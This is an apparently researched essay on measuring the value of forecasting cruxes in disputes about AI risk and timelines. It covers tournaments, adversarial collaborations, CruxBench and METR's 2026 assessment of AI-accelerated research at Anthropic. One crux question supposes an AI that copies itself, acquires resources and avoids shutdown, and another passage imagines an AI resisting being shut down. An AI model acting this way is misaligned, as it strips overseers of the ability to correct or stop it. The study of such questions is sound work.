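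Conversely, a question can bring two people closer together even if its answer would change only one person's mind. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of AI doom at 60% whether or not it does. The other gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving, and puts doom at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't. The first person's VOI is zero, but the VOD is about 0.52 from a starting disagreement of 1.28 (in base-10 logarithms), because the two would agree completely about doom if AGI arrived.

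This example also shows a weakness in the measure. It uses a compromise probability of 50% for AGI, which neither person believes. The second person is 99% sure that AGI won't arrive, in which case the two will disagree slightly more than they do now, so the question is divergent by that person's own figures. A positive VOD is more trustworthy if it stays positive when calculated with either person's q instead of the compromise. The research-speed question passes this check, with a VOD of 1.04 bits using A's q and 0.91 using B's.

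### How informative are real questions?

Real questions do much worse than the invented one about research speed. The best evidence comes from the Conditional Trees study of extinction risk from AI. McCaslin and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to describe increasingly strong signs of danger at successive dates. They turned these into 75 questions, adjusting thresholds where the answer would have been too predictable. They then calculated VOI from the eight forecasters' probabilities.

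McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two platforms. Nine of the 13 beat all ten. Here are the top three from each source:

| Source | Question | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| Interviews | AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, elections, travel or the like | 3.6% |
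| Interviews | Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Platforms | OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |
| Platforms | A machine passes the Turing test in a well-known long-term bet | 0.27% |
| Platforms | Brain emulation | 0.23% |

The interview questions resolving by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Those resolving between 2050 and 2070 were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

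Both advantages are relative to a very low base. Even the best question removed only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, and its deadline is 2050. The figures also depend on the main question. A platform question about AI reaching parity with human intelligence removed just 0.14%, although in a dispute about timelines it would be close to the main question. The table therefore doesn't show that revenue, say, is a better guide to timelines than a Turing test.

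The study also doesn't show that the interview questions would bring sceptics and worriers together. The eight forecasters were mostly sceptical of extinction, so the comparison measures what would inform sceptics. They tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the worried experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether AI had been aligned. The eight also judged each question in a minute or less. Even in the institute's adversarial collaboration, which had eleven people on each side, Rosenberg and colleagues found that a different group of participants could have changed much of the ranking of questions.

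McCaslin and colleagues have since posted the main question and four of the most informative indicators on Metaculus, along with paired questions on the chance of extinction if each indicator does or doesn't occur. These questions should eventually give larger samples, though the people who choose to answer them may be an unusual group.

### CruxBench and the price of a surprise

We can also observe what changes people's minds instead of relying on what they say would. CruxBench, which Dai and colleagues published in September 2026, uses Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The researchers chose 293 market questions on subjects other than sport, cryptocurrency and weather. For each question, they gave eight language models up to ten news articles about it and asked each model for one crux that would resolve within a window of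 at most 30 days. Another model then worked out when and how each crux had resolved.

The score is the size of the market's move, comparing the average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. For a move from p to p′ it is

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Researchers can't calculate the VOI of a single crux this way, because they see only the answer that came true. But the average of these scores over many cruxes estimates average VOI, provided that prices behave like consistent probabilities. Subtracting the new uncertainty from the old gives the same average in theory, but it can give a single crux a negative score even when people learned something. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits, so subtraction gives the scandal a score of -0.53 bits. The formula above gives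 it 0.74 bits.

| How the moment was chosen | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's cruxes | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4's cruxes | 0.013 |
| Five weaker models' cruxes | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| At random | 0.007 |
| In hindsight, the largest move | 0.129 |

For a market at 50%, the best model's average score is equivalent to a move of about seven points, compared with about five for a randomly chosen moment. Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin. Models with greater general capability wrote better cruxes, and newer models were already available when the benchmark appeared, so scores have probably improved since. Dai and colleagues could not easily test the latest models because their training data might include the outcomes of the events.

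Small differences in wording had large effects on a crux's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders in one prediction market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When the police arrested two people, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and hardly moved the price, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. When two models produced very similar cruxes with numerical thresholds, the thresholds differed 84% of the time.

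Scores like these can be too high for a weak question. Another market asked whether the Korean pop group NewJeans, then in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's question was whether the two sides would announce talks or plans to restart group activities. Llama-3.3-70B's was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. Both questions resolved yes on news of the group's return, and both scored 0.50 bits. But Llama's question would also have resolved yes if the members had said they were staying away.

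Unrelated news can also move a price when a crux resolves, and traders may have adjusted beforehand. About 64% of the cruxes resolved no because the window closed without the event, and by then the price may already have reflected most of the information. Dai and colleagues therefore ran a more direct check by giving other language models the cruxes and their answers and asking them to forecast the original market questions. With Claude's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176, a useful gain that supports the view that the scores measure more than lucky timing.

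A market price, however, combines traders' opinions into one number. CruxBench can show that an event changed the crowd's forecast, but not whether it brought optimists and pessimists closer together, so it has no equivalent of VOD.

### Naming a crux in advance

All these measures need someone to think of the right question first. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this for their own forecasts. They had models forecast the same event many times, then looked for factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They counted these questions as the real cruxes and compared them with the cruxes a model had named when asked beforehand.

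The two lists matched less often than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the cruxes between them at random. Before one college basketball game, for example, a model predicted that its forecasts would depend on free throws. The forecasts actually differed on, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reading a single finished forecast worked better than asking the model in advance, but still missed many cruxes.

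The study covered 59 basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus. Missing information could partly explain the failure on the Metaculus events, because the model naming the cruxes saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. It can't explain the failure on the basketball games, where the model had read the same scouting reports as the forecasts. But the researchers tested only whether the named cruxes were the ones the forecasts disagreed on, and did not measure how much settling each one would change a probability. A model might name a question that matters a great deal but on which all its forecasts agree.

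The study doesn't test people, who may be better at this than language models. But it does give a reason to be wary of only asking two opponents to list their cruxes. They could also each write out a full forecast and then look for the facts on which the two forecasts differ. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* similarly suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. This can reveal whether two people disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would mean, or whether one of them had never considered it.

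### The benchmark survey again

Researchers can't calculate VOI or VOD from forecasts and results alone. In Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey, the groups with shorter and longer timelines differed in their benchmark forecasts but hardly in their accuracy. Calculating VOI or VOD would also require knowing how far each group would have changed its timeline after a high or a low score, which the analysis doesn't report.

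Two groups can make different forecasts and still learn little from the result. Suppose one group expected a FrontierMath score of 45% and the other 35%, and each was 80% sure of being within 20 points, with the probabilities following a bell curve. The actual score of 40.7% was almost midway between the forecasts, so it would have favoured the first group by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. A score of 70% would have given a ratio of 3.4. Before the result, someone undecided between the groups should have expected to learn about 0.07 bits, more than from the yes-or-no benchmark question but much less than from the one about research speed.

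Timing may also have blurred the comparison. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Two people's forecasts could therefore differ because of when they answered the survey, not because of their views on AI timelines.

### Will people move as they said they would?

VOI and VOD assume that people will obey their own conditional probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that further research could check this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030. Until then, the best guide is probably Tetlock's experts, who often fell well short of the updates their own numbers required. If A and B behaved like them, the research-speed question would turn out as follows:

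| How A and B update | Gap after a yes | Gap after a no |
|---|---|---|
| As they said they would | 30 points | 30 points |
| Like the average fox | 38 points | 38 points |
| Like the average hedgehog | 61 points | 49 points |

If A and B were foxes, they would still get much of the benefit. If they were hedgehogs, a no would leave the gap between them almost unchanged. A yes would widen it from 50 points to 61, even with the same stated probabilities and an undisputed answer, because A would accept most of the evidence for their view and B would resist most of the evidence against theirs. A and B could include a few questions that resolve within months to find out, long before 2032, which kind of updater they are.

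## What happened when people who disagreed searched for cruxes together?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded 169 people for forecasting threats to humanity accurately and for persuading one another. After four months, the two main groups were still about as far apart on AI as when they started. A pair of researchers in 2021 and a group of 22 people in 2023 looked harder for near-term events that would separate their views, but neither found a strong one.

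### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters took part alongside experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation and incentives for participants to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

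The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so:

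| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

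If these four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65. The results aren't independent, because the same general progress contributed to all of them, but together they still favour the experts' view of how fast AI would improve.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

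The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero. The tournament's scores therefore can't be used to argue that either the worried or the unworried participants are better judges of extinction risk.

The test was weak, though. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The scores also mixed subjects, so a person who foresaw the olympiad medal but was too hopeful about carbon capture could come out as average. Comparing people's estimates of AI risk with their accuracy on AI questions alone would be more relevant, but too few of those questions have resolved to give a reliable result yet.

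### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had tried a less formal search for cruxes in late 2021. Both work on AI alignment and knew each other's arguments well. They disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought this could happen very suddenly. Christiano expected it to be fast but continuous, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it doubled in a single year.

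Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding an earlier event on which they differed, much as the participants in the July 2025 workshop did later. They mostly ended up with a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano restated the terms in a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. An existing challenge for AI systems also required developers to release their code beforehand, but Yudkowsky wanted to forecast only the ability, since a developer might have a good enough system and not release it.

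In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of at least 16% and Christiano 8%, a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. That would move an undecided person from 50% to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's view, while someone who was 90% confident in Christiano's view should still be 82% confident in it. The true ratio may be higher, because Yudkowsky said only "at least" 16%. If his real figure was 30%, the ratio would be nearly 4, but nobody can now give him credit for that figure because it wasn't written down.

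The question also looked unpromising beforehand. Both of them thought the answer would probably be no, and a no would have moved the undecided person only from 50% to 48%. Its VOI for that person was about 0.01 bits, less than a tenth that of the invented question about research speed. Oddly, the medal question separated the tournament's two groups better, with a ratio of 3.7, than it separated the two people who had picked it.

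Christiano also said in advance what a gold medal would change, which was more useful than the bet itself. It would raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, which matches the one bit of credit that Christiano said Yudkowsky would earn for a win. So Christiano never presented the olympiad as a way to settle the argument, which would have taken many such bets.

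### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would shift each person's view. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote the full report, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

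In the tournament, the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31.

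Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes or less each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if the event happened. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

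| Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Mean of the concerned | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose and their mean fell, so it isn't clear which way they moved. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But GPT-4 had just come out, and three of those six said they had moved because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

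### The best cruxes they found

The top question depended on whose mind it was supposed to change. All three of these resolve by the end of 2030:

| Best question for | Question | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptics | Will the tournament's median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | Removes 1.15% of the median sceptic's uncertainty |
| The concerned | Will three of five named alignment researchers, Christiano among them, say their estimate has halved? | Removes 2.43% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty |
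| The gap between them | Will METR or a similar evaluator find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? | Removes 5.35% of the median pair's disagreement |

Each camp would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. This needn't be tribal, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But the question about alignment researchers had no informational value for the median sceptic, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the median pair should expect the answer to increase their disagreement by about 10%.

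The METR question did better because nearly all the sceptics, and many of the concerned, thought a yes would be bad news. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic thought a yes had only a 1% chance of happening. Most of the expected narrowing of the gap between the two groups comes from a no, which would reassure the concerned.

Even this result is shakier than it looks. The 5.35% comes from one pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

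| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. So the best crux of the whole project would close about one percentage point of the 22.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues say 1.2 points, apparently because they applied the 5.35%, which is a share of the logarithmic measure, to the gap in points.)

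If we use each person's own probability instead of the compromise, the expected gap is 20.9 points with Blake's 15% and 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%. Yael's figure is exactly the same as today's gap because Blake would hardly move either way and, by Yael's own probability, Yael's estimate has to stay the same on average. So only Blake has reason to expect the answer to bring them closer.

The project also showed that a question can divide two groups sharply without being a crux. Participants forecast whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and every sceptic's forecast was below every concerned participant's. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried about a catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't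 change. Some thought it would show that dangerously powerful AI had arrived, and others that people had learned to control it. The median pair should expect the answer to push them about 5% further apart.

### Closer over a thousand years

The camps disagreed much less when the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe drop in how people rate their own lives. The last column uses the measure of disagreement that VOD is based on.

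| Median probability that AI causes | Sceptics | Concerned | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 1.53 bits |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 0.74 bits |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.06 bits |

About half of the disagreement goes away before anyone looks past 2100, simply because the question no longer requires nearly everybody to die. Many sceptics thought that killing every last human would be very hard even for a hostile AI. The longer period removes most of the rest. The concerned put nearly all their probability before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread theirs out, with 12% between 2100 and 2200 and 20% after that. (These are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up to the total.)

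The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed more about what would follow advanced AI than about whether it would arrive by 2100. Asked whether AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and powerful systems that nobody deployed widely, much of which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

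### The cruxes since 2023

One of the quick questions appears to have resolved already. It was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and the computer-checked proof that Alpöge found with Claude settled it in November 2026. Under the question's terms, a panel decides whether the key steps came from prompting an AI, but none seems to have ruled yet.

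The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned did, by 20% to 10%. It was also nearly useless as a crux. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no, and the median sceptic at 0.12% and 0.10%. Both camps therefore said in 2023 that one of the most celebrated achievements in AI would barely change their estimates of the risk that AI will destroy humanity. They gave the question only a few minutes' thought, but they answered it beforehand, so a sceptic from this group who is unmoved by the proof today isn't moving the goalposts.

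Most of the other questions stay open until 2030. The METR question could resolve sooner, but only if an evaluator finds all three abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. The sceptics' best crux depends on a new survey of the tournament's superforecasters in 2030. The institute doesn't appear to have surveyed the 22 participants again, so nobody knows whether three years of rapid progress have changed their minds when eight weeks of argument didn't.

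### Why did they move so little?

Misunderstanding probably isn't the main reason the disagreement persisted. At the end of the project, each camp wrote down the other's best arguments and mostly got them right. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one argument from the concerned camp's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

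That omission may matter, because the sceptics made the same argument in reverse, that humanity dies out only if many things go wrong. Suppose there are five independent steps, each as likely to go well as badly. The probability of extinction is 3% if extinction requires all five to go badly, but 97% if survival requires all five to go well. Two people can therefore agree about every step and still give extinction very different probabilities, and a forecast about any one step won't resolve their disagreement.

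This is close to saying that the camps had different priors. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with identical priors must assign the same probability if each knows the other's probability and knows that the other knows theirs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and it clearly fails here. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to many large mammals when humans arrived. Moving someone from 0.1% to 20% would take a likelihood ratio of about 250, and for the median sceptic even a yes on the METR question would have a likelihood ratio of only about 10. Still, "different priors" describes the disagreement more than it explains it, and Rosenberg and colleagues admit that they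 don't know why the two camps reason so differently.

The long horizon must also explain part of the result, because the period up to 2030 covers only seven of the 77 years in question. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, either. But the camps disagreed about plenty of events before 2030, such as the METR finding, and these events mostly wouldn't change their minds.

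The organizers also picked people because they disagreed strongly, and such people have usually heard the other side's arguments before. The 22 are therefore a poor guide to how the general public would respond, though they may be a fair guide to experts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in other fields who had worked with opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated, but scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

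Some of the questions were not very good. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes was 37%. When they spent an hour on almost the same question, it was 17%, lower than where they had started. Rankings based on such answers can't be very reliable. Participants may also have pictured different events. A concerned person told that an AI had resisted being shut down might imagine it fighting off a government, while a sceptic might imagine a technicality. The organizers also asked about only one event at a time, so they couldn't see how several surprises together would affect people's estimates.

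A more basic objection is that the result may not be a failure at all. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the participants got little new evidence about AI from talking and reading comments. People who hear arguments they already know shouldn't move much. When real news did arrive, some of the concerned participants responded to it, even though they had often said that particular policies would make little difference to them.

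This is a good defence of the small movement, but not of the sceptics' starting forecasts. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 0.4% chance that the concerned camp's figure of 25% is right, because 0.4% of 25% is already 0.1%. That is a lot of confidence that 11 well-informed people are wrong, especially after 80 hours of studying their case. The concerned camp doesn't have this problem, because someone at 25% could still think the sceptics are probably right.

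Another commenter on the institute's summary drew the opposite lesson, writing that if an argument can't persuade a group of smart people with excellent forecasting records, that is a very strong sign the argument isn't good enough. It would be a stronger sign if those people had forecast AI as well as they had forecast other things. In the tournament, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall, and they gave much lower probabilities than the experts did to what AI went on to achieve. But this gives the experts only limited support too, because the concerned participants said that most advances in AI's abilities would barely change their estimate of the risk.

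## What has changed minds about AI timelines, and had people named it in advance?

Several well-known forecasters changed their minds in 2026, some within days of a single report. Whether cruxes played a part depends on what these forecasters had said beforehand would change their views.

### What Narayanan told Cotra

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who had written the Bio Anchors report, discussed possible tests of the normal-technology view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra asked what Narayanan would think if he could see exactly how AI companies use their own systems, and saw them rapidly deferring to AI in very broad areas, with AI reaching the level of a team leader, handling procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be really strong evidence and "would substantially change my views" on much of what they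 had discussed.

He named other observations that would count too:

| Observation | Narayanan's response |
|---|---|
| A small team builds an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell | "Super convincing" |
| A general-purpose personal assistant works well straight away in 2025 or 2026 | A "big shift" |
| Skills learned in games carry over to open-ended tasks | A point against the idea that the outside world limits AI's speed |
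| Developers produce a real-world ability, such as driving, mostly in a laboratory | The most convincing kind of experiment |

All of these could happen well before strong AGI, the test that he and Kapoor later accepted. But Narayanan gave no thresholds or probabilities because, he told Cotra, he thinks yes-or-no forecasting questions are too narrow. He would rather collect many indicators and let people judge which worldview fits the evidence better. That leaves a lot to argue about once the indicators are collected, such as how many areas count as broad.

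The condition about deference also seems to conflict with Narayanan's earlier statement in the conversation that AI's impact on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Perhaps deference inside an AI company would still be relevant because the company is also an organization with budgets and deadlines. If it could learn to trust AI with them in a year or two, other organizations might not need decades.

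On the public evidence, the condition has not been met. The closest thing to the look inside an AI company that Cotra imagined is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, the evaluator where she now works. Anthropic's staff told METR in 2026 that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. But the assessment covered research, so it is weak evidence about who handles Anthropic's procurement. Understanding AI was still using the wedding-planning task in November 2026 as an example of what the models behind the Riemann proof might find hard.

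Narayanan gave his July 2026 keynote, which made an exception for a discontinuity, four months before METR published. He did not commit, in the keynote or in his answer to Cotra, to changing his mind if research became faster while people still directed it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The figure depends quite heavily on the method:

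| Basis of the estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent gains look too large, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it said other factors had probably mattered in late 2025.

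Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Those who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and METR found them hard to interpret, but they don't necessarily contradict a doubling. If half the time in a research project goes on waiting for experiments, which AI doesn't shorten, making the other half six times as fast would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.7, and making it 12 times as fast would raise that only to 1.8.

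Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he defends the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of an intelligence explosion complains that the published report "is missing too much". Cotra also called for far more and better concrete evidence.

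How far a reader should move therefore depends on how much they trust METR. Suppose two readers each give a 30% chance that AI is already greatly accelerating Anthropic's research, and both think METR would reach its conclusion 80% of the time if this were true. The first thinks METR would also reach it 10% of the time if it were false, and should move to 77%. The second puts that figure at 30%, because Anthropic controlled the access or because benchmarks mislead, and should move only to 53%. Both readers are being reasonable, and seeing the unpublished evidence could bring their estimates closer together.

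There are some reasons to trust METR. It takes no payment from Anthropic, and its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR was also willing to contradict the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. But METR depends on companies for access, and it noted that criticizing the redactions could reduce that access.

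### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in both directions. Around the start of 2026 it pushed them later, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. By April his median had moved to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

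By the summer the project preferred to forecast from coding uplift, because it is easier to say what uplift would amount to an automated coder than what test score would. In Kokotajlo's simplest version, AI doubled programmers' speed, the gain over working unaided was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would need to make coding 20 times as fast. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, it would take 15 months. Anyone who looked at this model before November could see that news about uplift would change the forecast.

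METR published its assessment on November 5. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario in "AI 2027". They called this "very unexpected". They also gave new forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

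The project put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about that figure, but the same calculation on METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4. If the right starting figure is the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. (The 1.9 that "AI 2027" had predicted for the end of 2026 isn't directly comparable, because it described research alone, while METR's estimate also covers progress from added computing power.)

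Among those who shortened their timelines in November, the project came closest to having named its crux in advance. It had chosen which kind of measurement mattered, based its forecasts on it, and revised them when a surprising result arrived. But it hadn't published how much each possible result would change its forecasts, so nobody can say whether the revision was the right size. The project wrote quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, though probably not ones that would undermine the main conclusions.

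### Other tests named before November

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos scored well above trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed several possible explanations. Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind. It might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it couldn't keep increasing at that rate. AI might have begun to learn general skills for working as an agent. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had started, though Todd doubted this last explanation.

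METR's findings count against the training-compute explanation on that list, but not against catching up, since METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually slow. By November, Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data had Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. Writing down the rival explanations beforehand makes it much easier to see what the new evidence changed.

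The clearest condition was the title of a spring 2026 piece by Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Anthropic's staff had reported roughly that gain in an internal survey, but Redwood questioned exactly what the survey had asked and how long people had spent answering. By autumn the self-reported figure had tripled to 12x. The condition was about actual productivity, though, so outsiders still can't tell whether it has been met.

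### Patel and mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the people building AI, had also named a test. In 2023 he asked Grant Sanderson, who makes educational math videos, whether an AI that could win olympiad gold wouldn't "just be AGI". Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and in the mid-2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel called that answer wise and correct. He then asked Sanderson nearly the same question about a Millennium Prize problem.

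The obstacle Patel stressed in these years was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as a person does in a new job. Notes to a 2025 episode of the Limitless Podcast give his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 as 60%. In February 2026 he was still pressing Dario Amodei about learning on the job, and Mowshowitz called him "remarkably obsessed" with the subject in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026).

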